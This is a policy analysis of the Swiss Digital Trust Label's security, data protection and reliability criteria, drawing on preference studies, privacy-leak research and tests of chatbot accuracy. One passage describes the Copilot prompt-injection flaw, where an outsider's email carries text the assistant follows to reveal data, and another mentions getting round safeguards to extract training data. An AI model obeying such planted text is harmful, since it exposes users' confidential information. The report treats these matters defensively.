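Forced choices deal with this by making people give up one thing to get another. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe two or more versions of a product that differ in several features, and the participant picks one. Version A might be more accurate but slower than version B. After hundreds of people have made several such choices, researchers can use a statistical model to estimate a weight for each feature, meaning how much it adds to or subtracts from a version's appeal. If V is the sum of a version's weights, the probability of choosing A over B in the usual model is 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)), which is 50% when the two sums are equal. Dividing one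 weight by another shows how much of one feature people would give up to get more of the other.

### What people choose when they can't have everything

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 11 ethical principles common in AI guidelines. Their 829 participants in the United States, China, Germany and Australia chose between AI systems for medical, financial or educational use. Privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency ranked highest overall, and sustainability and solidarity ranked near the bottom, although the order varied by country and type of use.

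The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no specific preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group ethically disengaged and suggest that it leaves such matters to regulators. Some may instead have clicked through the questions without much thought, which can look the same in the data. Either way, many of them would probably have scored most of the principles highly on a rating scale, so the high averages in rating studies likely include many people whose choices hardly depend on the criteria.

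The 11 principles don't include accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether people would accept more mistakes in return for more privacy. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. They gave 802 Australians aged 40 to 74 a series of choices between two screening programmes that used AI. The programmes differed in the AI's role, its accuracy, its owner, how well its data represented all women, the use of patients' data, and the waiting time for results.

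| Difference between two otherwise identical programmes | Weight | Share predicted to choose the programme with this feature |
|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate than all radiologists, compared with 75% of them | +0.55 | 63% |
| A foreign company owns the AI for profit, compared with the health department | −0.84 | 30% |
| AI alone reads the scans, compared with two specialists who see the AI's results | −1.15 | 24% |
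| Anonymised data may help to improve the AI, compared with use for the patient's own care only | +0.03 | 51% |

The weights come from Pearce and colleagues, who estimated a weight of 0.022 for each percentage point of accuracy. The 0.55 is that figure times 25, and the shares follow from the formula above. Each extra day of waiting had a weight of −0.030, and replacing one of the two specialists with AI had a weight of −0.300, so participants would accept the replacement if they got their results ten days sooner.

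Accuracy clearly mattered, and privacy was the only one of the six features with no significant effect. The apparent reversal of the order in the rating studies may be due to how mild the privacy options were. In the worst one, a public screening service would use data that no longer identified the patient to improve its own AI, and few people would turn down a better cancer test over that. The result might have been quite different if one option had included a one in ten chance that an insurer would see the scan. A choice experiment measures how much the differences between its options matter to people, so nearly any feature can look trivial if those differences are small.

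Ownership had a greater effect than the difference between the lowest and highest accuracy offered, yet none of the Digital Trust Label's four headings covers ownership. A survey that only asked women to rate those headings would not have shown this effect.

People also disagree more than the averages show. Pearce and colleagues found that 40% of participants cared about accuracy above all, 42% were strongly against AI and 18% had concerns about it. An accuracy criterion would matter a lot to the first group, but probably no criterion would win over those strongly against AI.

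Accuracy, or something close to it, ranks high in most research on medical AI. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 choice experiments, including the Australian one, that covered 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses. However, researchers most often tested features related to ease of use (60 of 163). The most common of these, the format in which the AI presents its results, was the least important feature in nine of the 30 uses. Researchers, like label designers, seem able to misjudge what matters to users.

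It isn't clear how far this applies outside medicine. A wrong diagnosis can kill, so patients have good reason to put effectiveness first, but someone choosing a music app may well care more about their data. There are also fewer experiments outside medicine. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) notes that many research groups in human-computer interaction don't yet routinely use choice methods, even though the field often has to weigh accuracy against transparency and convenience against privacy. For most services that could carry the Digital Trust Label, it is still unknown whether users care more about privacy or accuracy.

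### What people say they would pay

Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a label for data security and privacy. She adapted the criteria from the Digital Trust Label, and her label showed a low, intermediate or high level. Participants then saw two levels side by side and said what percentage more they would pay for the product with the higher one.

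The premium was larger for bigger improvements, and trust rose and anxiety fell with each level. A label in words produced more trust than one in pictures, but people offered more for products with the picture label. Pfeuffer reports the evidence for the price effect as a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a model with the effect and a model without it. The factor is very large, so the effect is almost certainly real, but the factor doesn't measure the size of the premium. A tiny premium that everyone agreed on could produce an equally large factor.

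*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) presented the products more realistically, with pictures, invented brand logos and advertising slogans. The 100 participants, all from Germany or Austria, saw a traffic-light label that combined the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Trust, acceptance, the intention to use the product and the extra price participants would pay all rose as the label went from red to green. The slogans made no difference, and the label did not affect what participants thought of the brand. The colours had a stronger effect on participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI.

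In both experiments, people rated products without a label about the same as products with a middle-level label. Scharowski and colleagues point out that with a pass-only mark like the Digital Trust Label, a service without the label may have failed the audit or never applied. If people treat an unlabelled product as average, a poor service loses little by staying out of the scheme.

The traffic light in the second experiment looked the same as the picture label in the first and had a similar effect on trust, though it stood for very different criteria. Pfeuffer tentatively suggests that labels may therefore work whatever their exact criteria are. This makes it hard to treat the price people put on a label as a measure of how much they value what it covers. She described the seven criteria to her participants but not how the label combined them, so they could only react to the overall colour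 and may have been paying for a green light. Both experiments were fairly small, and they involved different people. A proper test would randomly assign different criteria to the same logo.

Participants did not spend any money in either experiment. People can easily say they would pay 20% more for a hypothetical fridge, and asking them how much more they would pay encourages answers above zero.

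### When the money is real

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people bid for a privacy label with money they could otherwise keep. They first chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and one worth 35 coins that an AI system had personalised using their data. If they chose the personalised basket, their data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then raise a later price by 30 coins. Half of the participants knew that the risk of a leak was 30%, while the other half knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

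Participants could then bid between 0 and 30 coins for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price in the same range, and anyone who bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Since the bid decided whether people bought the label but not the price, they had no reason to bid more or less than the label was worth to them.

The personalised basket was worth 15 coins more than the standard one, so nobody should have bid more than 15 for the label, because anyone who had to pay more than that was better off with the standard basket. People who had already accepted the risk should have bid less. Someone who faced a 30% risk and cared only about money had an expected loss of 0.3 × 30 = 9 coins and should have bid 9.

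People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, compared with 13.6 for those who hadn't. When the risk was known to be 30%, users bid 17.3 coins, almost twice their expected loss. Erlei and colleagues see this as strong demand for verified privacy labels and for certainty about leaks.

Bids in the experiment's comparison group, however, suggest that people were paying mostly to avoid a possible loss, whatever caused it. In that group no data could leak, but people who used the AI risked a random surcharge of the same 30 coins. They bid about as much to avoid the surcharge as the other groups bid to avoid a leak. The average bid is also less informative than it looks, because 15 was both the theoretical maximum and the exact middle of the permitted range, and people who were unsure what to bid may have settled near the middle.

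Concern about privacy did show up in people's behaviour. When the size of the risk was uncertain, 56% of the comparison group used the AI, compared with 42% of people whose preference data, such as their attitude to risk, could leak and 34% of those whose gender, age and income range could leak. People who learnt that their own data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins, worth about six cents, whereas those who learnt that they had to pay the surcharge didn't.

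Earlier research found people less willing to pay for privacy. Erlei and colleagues cite field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for a more private option. They also cite studies in which people demanded considerable sums to reveal sensitive facts but would pay only small sums to protect the same facts. Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. The stated concern may still be real, since it makes little sense to pay extra for a promise one can't check.

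A credible label could in theory close part of that gap. But Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that the label in the experiment was a best case. It worked perfectly, everyone believed in it, and the loss it prevented was immediate and easy to calculate. Data could still leak despite the Digital Trust Label, perhaps years later, and few users could estimate their loss. People would probably pay less for a label like that, even if they rated data protection at 85 out of 100.

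## Security, data protection and privacy worries

The Digital Trust Label is most likely to match public concerns in security and data protection, the two categories that people rate as most important.

### What the criteria require

The 14 security criteria are mostly good practice for any online service. Under version 3 of the Swiss Digital Initiative's catalogue, the provider must encrypt data when sending and storing it, stop attackers from guessing passwords by brute force, and release security updates promptly. Programmers must not write encryption keys and similar secrets into the software. If personal data leaks, the provider has 72 hours to tell the authorities and the people affected. This is stricter than the GDPR, which sets the same deadline for telling the authorities but no fixed deadline for telling the people affected.

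Criterion 11 requires the provider to keep looking for and fixing security flaws, including "model or prompt hacking", and to publish a contact for researchers who find flaws. Criterion 14, new in 2024, requires the provider to "implement and monitor legal and technical restrictions on AI systems". The catalogue doesn't specify the restrictions, so an auditor could accept almost any restriction.

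The data protection criteria (15 to 23) mostly follow the GDPR. The provider must explain in plain language why it processes personal data. Where it relies on consent, it must ask separately for each purpose and make withdrawal easy. It must tell users how long it will keep their data or, if it can't name a period, explain why and review this regularly. It must give users a copy of their data within 30 days of a request. For AI, the provider must also explain how it uses personal data at every stage, from design to monitoring, and offer an opt-in. Criterion 23 deals with models that reveal personal data from their training.

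### Security, data protection, privacy and safety

Security, data protection, privacy and safety are easy to mix up. A mental health chatbot is secure if outsiders can't break in and read the chats. Data protection is about whether the provider handles the chats lawfully, for example by using them only for purposes it has told users about. Privacy in the wider sense includes what others can infer. A provider that keeps chats securely and lawfully might still work out from a user's sleep problems and choice of words that she is depressed, even though she never said so. Safety is about harm from the chatbot itself, such as advice to stop taking a medicine.

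The label's first two headings cover security and data protection. Privacy in the wider sense fits neither well, and safety, to the extent that the label covers it at all, falls mainly under the other two. Know Center's *TrustworthyAI Assessment Guideline 2026* (2026) instead puts the requirement that an AI system harm nobody under "data protection and security", perhaps because German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both security and safety. Someone who saw similar headings on the Austrian seal and the Swiss label could easily assume that both cover the same requirements.

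### Which worries the criteria cover

In the table, "tested" means that a criterion sets a requirement that directly addresses the worry, and "touched" means that a criterion addresses only part of the worry or sets no clear standard. Each rating is based on the quoted wording from version 3.

| Worry | Criteria | Deciding words | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or exposes my data | 1, 2, 4, 11, 13 | "monitor, identify, and rectify security vulnerabilities and/or breaches" | Tested |
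| The company trains its AI on my chats | 15, 17 | "providing the option to opt-in" | Tested |
| The company secretly shares my data | 15, 22 | "names of third parties with whom such personal data has been shared" | Touched |
| The AI reveals my data to someone else | 23 | "best efforts" | Touched |
| I can't take back what a model has already learned | 18, 21 | "either anonymise or delete the personal data" | Touched |
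| The company infers my health or politics | None | None | Omitted |

#### Breaches

The criteria are most useful for preventing careless mistakes. In October 2026 the website Cybernews found that 302.ai, a service that gives access to many AI models, had exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody had confirmed any malicious access, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the company had left a database open on the internet. Encryption alone might not have helped, because cloud storage often decrypts files automatically for anyone who is allowed to open them. But a provider that looked for weaknesses, as criterion 11 requires, should have found an open database quickly.

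Break-ins that leave no trace are harder to deal with. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos put secrets, such as web links and login keys, into two million prompts and waited to see whether anyone used them. Each secret appeared in only one place, so any use meant that someone had read that prompt. The test uncovered break-ins at three companies that run AI models for other services. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the earliest break-in began in mid-July and that none of the three companies knew about the break-ins until the researchers told them.

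Encrypting data in transit and in storage doesn't prevent this kind of theft, because the host has to decrypt a prompt before a model can process it. The attacker in the largest breach apparently copied prompts as they arrived. The 72-hour rule doesn't help either until the provider learns of the breach. An auditor who visited in June would have found no break-in and perhaps good procedures, and the label would then have been valid for three years.

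#### Hidden sharing

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026, 17 of them for health, legal or educational questions. They found that 21 sent the titles of users' chats to outside tracking companies, and nine sent the exact words of the prompt. At 15 of the 21, a single company received both the chat content and the user's email address. Some of the health chatbots passed on a message about anxiety and poor sleep.

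Much of this sharing was probably accidental. Website owners install tracking scripts to count visitors and measure advertising, and these scripts routinely collect the title of each page. On a shop's website the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", but a chatbot usually generates a title that summarises the user's question. The privacy policies mentioned trackers that recorded page views and clicks, but not that the data could include what people had asked. Several said that the company didn't share data for targeted advertising.

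This conflicts with criterion 15, since users didn't know what was happening to their data. An auditor might not notice the conflict, though. If the company doesn't know what its trackers collect, its documents and its privacy policy will agree with each other, and the list of third parties that it gives users under criterion 22 may leave out the trackers. Bekos and colleagues had to record the traffic leaving the browser to find the leaks. When they examined nine of the services more closely, six leaked a title or prompt as soon as the user sent a message, but the other three did so only when the user moved between chats. An auditor who only sent one prompt would have missed those three.

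The researchers tested from the United States and accepted every cookie request, so a user who was in Europe or refused cookies might have had less data shared. But many people accept cookies, and few would take that as permission to send their questions about anxiety to an advertising company. The trackers in question were removed from ChatGPT and Grok during the study.

In the Dragos test, an unnamed Chinese AI developer opened the secret links in about two-thirds of the prompts that included an explicit request not to collect or keep the data, according to The Hacker News. Some of these prompts had gone to American hosting companies that resell the developer's models. A prompt typed into a labelled chatbot could pass through several companies before reaching the one that keeps it.

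#### Inferences

None of the 23 criteria mentions health or political opinions, although the GDPR gives both special protection. The closest is criterion 41, under fair user interaction, which requires the provider to state which user-related data the AI system processes, but not what the provider concludes from it. The catalogue doesn't define personal data, so whether the term covers a conclusion such as "probably depressed" may depend on the auditor. If a strict auditor decided that it did, the user could ask for a copy of the conclusion under criterion 22.

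### Could a labelled service have had these problems?

None of the AI services in the following three cases is known to hold the label. The cases are still useful for testing the criteria, because the public record shows roughly what each company did.

#### Published conversations

Nolan (August 2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical questions and at least one password. When users pressed a "share" button, often just to send a chat to a friend, Grok put the chat on a public web page without warning them.

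Grok could have met all 14 security criteria because nobody broke in, but it would have failed on data protection because users didn't know that what they shared would be published. Criterion 38 also bans "Privacy Zuckering", a nickname for designs that lead people to share more than they intend.

ChatGPT had a similar problem a few weeks earlier. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* quotes OpenAI's security chief as saying that users had to choose a chat and then tick a box to make it visible to search engines. There was also a notice that the chat could appear in search results. Even with these steps, Google indexed over 4,500 chats, some of them highly personal. The pages didn't name the user, but CPO Magazine notes that OpenAI didn't appear to have removed identifying details that people had typed in themselves.

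Criteria 15 to 17 require an unticked box and a plain notice, so a service that met every criterion could have had this problem. OpenAI dropped the feature, calling it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*), and acknowledged that people could too easily share things by accident. An auditor who asked a few dozen users what they thought the box did might have found the problem before the launch.

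#### New terms for training on chats

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, announced that it would train its models on the chats of consumers who allowed it. According to heise online's *Opt-out required*, it had not trained on consumers' chats before. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to allow it. If they agreed, the company would keep their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days.

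For the label, the design of the choice matters most. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes a large "Accept" button above a smaller switch that was already on. Criterion 17 bans pre-ticked boxes, and a switch that starts on has the same effect, so an auditor would probably have objected. With the switch off by default, the same policy could have passed, even with five-year retention, because criterion 19 requires the provider to state a period but sets no maximum.

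King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six leading American developers for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. If "option to opt-in" means that training is off until the user turns it on, all six would have failed criterion 15. Four of the six also appeared to train on children's chats, which none of the data protection criteria specifically addresses.

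#### An assistant tricked into revealing data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw that let an outsider extract information from it through "AI command injection" (GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025)). A language model receives the user's request and any documents it needs as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read. An email from a stranger can therefore contain text that the assistant treats as an instruction.

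Security researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The official record lists no known exploitation.

This is close to criterion 11, under which a provider takes reports from researchers and fixes the flaws they find. A service that met every criterion could therefore have had the same flaw, and an audit might not have found it, because no criterion requires anyone to try to trick the assistant before it goes on sale. Criterion 14 could fill this gap if it included a specific restriction, such as barring an assistant from opening confidential files while it reads mail from outside the company.

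### How a model can reveal its training data

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from what comes before it. It mostly picks up general patterns, such as what a phone number looks like, but it sometimes also retains a particular phone number. Researchers call this memorisation, which *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) defines as retaining information tied to specific training examples instead of patterns that apply more widely.

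Suppose a user types a woman's name followed by "phone number:". A model that has learnt only the general pattern of phone numbers gives each correct digit a chance of about one in ten, so the chance of producing all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If her number appeared many times in the training data and the model gives each correct digit a 95% chance, the chance of producing the whole number is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The user can then get her number without breaking into any system, even if the provider deleted the original document years ago.

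Larger models memorise more of their training data, and models are more likely to memorise a text the more often it appears in that data, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The paper also describes how researchers got around the safeguards of commercial systems and extracted training data on a large scale. Removing names, addresses and identification numbers before training reduces the risk but doesn't always eliminate it.

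#### Why "best efforts" is hard to audit

Under criterion 23, the provider must make "the best efforts" to prevent such leaks. The foundation's soft wording is reasonable, because nobody can guarantee that a large model will never reveal anything, and a strict ban might have excluded every service that uses one. But the criterion doesn't specify which measures are enough or how much leakage is too much. It also doesn't require the provider to document its efforts, although criterion 43 requires this for bias in personalised content.

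By contrast, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, expects certification to be based on "standardized and specified" measures that demonstrably improve compliance (EDPB (2025)).

Testing the model directly has limits too. If a model reveals no personal data in response to 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, its true leak rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day would leak personal data about 1,000 times a day. The test would be even weaker evidence about deliberate extraction, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random.

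Averages can also hide the people most at risk. *TRAP* (2026) describes an audit that tested whether it was possible to identify whose records had been used to train medical imaging models. Across all patients, the attempt was barely more accurate than guessing, but for some it succeeded almost every time. These patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

A good result for one model is weak evidence of how another will do. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply once a text has appeared often enough, but that the threshold varies a lot between models and even between training runs. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) examines how fine-tuning, or later training on new data, can also bring back privacy risks that seemed to be gone. Many companies that might apply for the label rent a model from another firm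 and have never seen its training data, so they don't know what to test for.

Developers can test whether a model leaks its training data by planting invented secrets in that data, some once and some many times, and measuring how often the finished model outputs them. A trust label could require developers to publish the result for each new model. This wouldn't prove that real data is safe, but it would give auditors a number to compare between services.

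### What consent leaves out

The label probably covers worries about security, data protection and privacy better than any others people report about AI. For data theft and training on chats, it sets specific requirements, some of which go beyond the law or common practice. It has nothing comparable for job loss or loss of human control. It is weaker on what happens to data after it leaves the user's screen. Auditors could improve this by using the researchers' methods of sending marked prompts through a service and watching where they turn up.

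The data protection criteria rely heavily on informing users and asking their permission, a weakness that better auditing would not fix. Someone who asks a chatbot how to help a friend with a drinking problem reveals the friend's health, but the friend is never asked for consent. Neither are people whose details a developer collected from the web. Criterion 23 gives them some protection, but only "the user" has the rights to information, access and withdrawal.

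Withdrawing consent also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the data. Anthropic's users could change the setting at any time, but according to ICAI this affected only future chats. The catalogue requires withdrawal to be easy but doesn't specify what effect it must have. Retraining a large model after every withdrawal would be very expensive, so it would be more honest to require providers to tell users, before they agree, that the decision can't be fully undone.

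The criteria also don't limit what data a provider may ask for. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more data than they need, but none of the label's data protection criteria repeats this rule. Criterion 32 covers it only indirectly, by requiring the provider to document that it obeys the law. A service could ask for far more data than it needs, explain this clearly and still get the label as long as users agreed. Fixed limits would protect people who click "accept" without reading. For example, a ban on outside trackers on any page that displays a chat would have prevented most of the leaks that Bekos and colleagues found. It would also have protected the friend with the drinking problem.

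## Reliability and wrong answers

A chatbot can keep its users' data safe and still give them false information. Most Americans say they trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. Most of the 13 criteria under the Digital Trust Label's "reliability" heading are about something other than whether a chatbot's answers are true.

### Two meanings of reliability

Engineers call a service reliable if it stays available and does what its provider says it does. A bank's website is reliable in this sense if customers can log in at any hour and their payments go through. When people call a newspaper or a doctor reliable, they mean that the information they get is correct. The difference hardly matters for a payment system, because a system that works as described also produces the right result. It matters more for a chatbot, which can respond within two seconds all year and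 still be wrong a quarter of the time without any malfunction.

Researchers who test AI often use "reliability" to mean correctness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as consistently correct output and explicitly excludes the stability of the service. The Swiss Digital Initiative mostly uses the word to describe the service, and its catalogue lists four topics under reliability: updates, resilience to outages, functional reliability and accountability.

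### What the criteria require

| Subject | Criteria | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the service running | 26, 27 | Publish how long it will support the service; test its backups and recovery plans regularly |
| Behaving as described | 24, 28 | Show the software version and share what it can about the AI model; describe the functions and keep to the description |
| Payment and delivery | 29, 30 | Run secure and precise billing; meet the standards of its trade for deliveries |
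| Accountability | 31, 32, 33 | Identify itself; document that it obeys the law; deal with complaints promptly and offer a way to settle disputes |
| Fairness and origin of content | 25, 36 | Review its systems against standards of fairness; record who made or changed a piece of content |
| Correct answers | 34, 35 | Tell users where the AI may be unreliable; have a policy for reviewing and improving accuracy |

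A provider can meet the requirements in the first four rows of the table without looking at any of its AI's answers. Users still have good reason to want backups and a working complaints desk, especially if they keep years of notes in an app.

Criterion 28 comes closest to an exception because it requires the service to operate "in strict accordance" with its description. If a provider promised correct information about medicines, every wrong answer would breach the criterion. But the provider writes the description, and if it promises only "AI-generated answers that may contain errors", a wrong answer wouldn't be a breach. The criterion may discourage exaggerated advertising, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

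Criteria 34 and 35 date from the 2024 update. Criterion 34 requires users to be aware of the "contexts where the AI might not be reliable". The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't specify any context, so a strict auditor should reject it. A useful notice would say, for example, that the chatbot is poor at judging whether a symptom is urgent. The provider can write that only if it has tested the chatbot on such questions, which criterion 34 doesn't require. Such a notice also helps only if users act on it, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

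Criterion 35 requires a policy for reviewing the system, both routinely and after unexpected results or user feedback, to improve its accuracy. An auditor can easily check that the policy exists. A service that raised its share of correct answers from 60% to 62% would have improved, and nothing in the wording suggests that it would fail the criterion.

Criterion 42, the strongest requirement on accuracy, comes under fair user interaction. It requires the provider to have "specific mechanisms" for assessing the accuracy of its algorithms and to let users ask for a human to review an output. The foundation wrote it mainly for automated decisions and extended it to generated content in 2024. Someone whose loan application is rejected by an algorithm knows there is a decision to contest, and a bank employee can reopen the file. But a chatbot user has no reason to ask for a review of an answer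 that is wrong but plausible, and the reviewer would need to know the subject. The criterion sets no deadline for the review.

Reviews would also be hard to provide at scale. According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week. If one in a thousand of them asked for a review, OpenAI would have more than 230,000 answers to check each week.

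None of the 43 criteria sets a minimum accuracy or requires the provider to publish an accuracy figure.

### A health chatbot that passes

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that tells people whether their symptoms call for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or rest at home. The company tests its backups, publishes a support period and answers complaints within two days. It warns users that the chatbot is less reliable for children and for rare diseases. Every three months it tests the model on a set of cases, discusses the results internally and adjusts the system. A nurse reviews any answer on request. This company meets every reliability criterion and also criterion 42.

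A chatbot with a trust label could still be wrong very often. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 real cases that people had described in an online community. They asked each model about each case ten times and compared the advice with what two physicians had agreed on. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode on, one of the newest models tested, was wrong in 217 of 450 answers (48%).

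All but one of those 217 errors recommended more urgent care than the person needed. An unnecessary appointment wastes time and money, but it is far less dangerous than advice to stay home during a heart attack. Nearly all the models recognised both emergencies in the set every time, though two cases are too few to show that they would generally do so. The company could reasonably prefer an overcautious chatbot to one that is right more often but misses emergencies, and a simple minimum accuracy requirement would count against that choice. Users would presumably still want to know that about half of the advice was wrong and that the errors were almost always overcautious, but the label doesn't require anyone to tell them.

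### How often assistants are wrong

Error rates for consumer assistants vary widely from one test to another, even within health. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) provide the largest body of evidence from real use in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found 15,555 health conversations, and had another AI model score how risky the responses were. In each country, between 21% and 26% of the conversations contained at least one high-risk response.

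One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 61, about half. In 56, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the problem was, and some conversations had both faults. If this sample is typical of the high-risk conversations, roughly one health conversation in ten contained seriously bad advice. The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because each conversation got the score of its worst response and longer conversations have more chances to include a bad one. GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria.

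In June 2026, journalists reported a similar figure from a test of five popular chatbots, in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic" (Houston, 2026, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*).

Chatbots do much better on standard questions about a known disease. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* found no harmful advice in 100 answers from five models, although some answers left out key information. Even on this kind of question, the sources chatbots cite can be unreliable. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, 18% to 50% of the references ChatGPT gave for its answers about a skin condition did not exist.

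The results on news are just as mixed. Journalists from 18 countries checked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, and found problems in almost half. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than four search engines, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). The AI summaries above search results did worse.

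The models improved between the two tests, but the tests also measured different things. The broadcasters marked answers down for errors, poor sourcing and missing context, while NPR and NewsGuard tested whether a chatbot went along with a false claim.

### Why one accuracy figure is hard to certify

An auditor would have to decide which questions to ask before putting an accuracy figure on a label, because the same chatbot can score differently on different mixes of questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of general questions right but only 70% of questions about a person's own symptoms. If 80% of the questions are general, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If only 20% are general, it is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

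Real differences can be larger than this. In the test by Kopka and colleagues, o1-mini was right 97% of the time when a case needed an ordinary appointment, but only 15% of the time when the person could safely stay at home. It scored 74% overall because 30 of the 45 cases needed an appointment and 13 could stay at home. If 13 had needed an appointment and 30 could have stayed at home, the same model would have scored about 43%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a comparable gap in real conversations. Between 33% and 48% of conversations about symptoms or existing conditions were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those asking for general health information.

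For a chatbot that does only one job, an auditor can defend a particular mix of test questions. Kopka and colleagues chose their mix to match the cases that people bring to online advice services. But people ask a general-purpose chatbot about tax, recipes, chest pain and computer code, and only the provider can see the proportions. A longer test doesn't solve this problem. If a chatbot scores 90% on 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about two points either way, but the score still applies only to that mix of questions.

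The right answer can also depend on who is asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rescored 5,657 of the conversations, taking into account what the user had told ChatGPT earlier, such as a past operation or an eating disorder. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe turned out to be high-risk for that user. Fitness advice went from one of the best records to one of the worst. An auditor who types standard questions into a new account would miss these errors.

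#### Right once and right every time

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. One of the models that Kopka and colleagues tested, o4-mini-high, gave both right and wrong advice on 20 of the 45 cases.

Kelly and colleagues tested how consistently the strongest models of late 2026 answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

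If mistakes were random, a model with 97% accuracy would answer a question correctly on all 16 tries only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same few questions. A small gap between models on one try can still become a large one when all 16 answers must be correct. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

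We can infer little about everyday use from these percentages, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. But the percentages show that a label would have to specify which kind of accuracy it reports. Someone who asks a chatbot one question cares about its accuracy on a single try, while a clinic that wants to use the chatbot for every patient needs to know whether it gets the same case right every time.

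#### Changes after the audit

The model an auditor tested may be retired long before its label expires. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to the next version, so anyone still using the old name got answers from a different model.

A provider can change the accuracy without replacing the model. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer, and less reasoning is cheaper. When Kelly and colleagues turned this setting from high to low on Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for 16 correct answers fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. On mathematical and similar tasks it fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A provider could make this change without changing the software version that criterion 24 requires it to show.

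Updates can also improve a service. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and 2026, when it ran on different models. The number of fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57, an increase small enough to be due to chance, and no fully accurate answer got worse. Kopka and colleagues found no overall improvement from older to newer models, so an auditor can't assume that a service will be at least as accurate in its third year as in its first.

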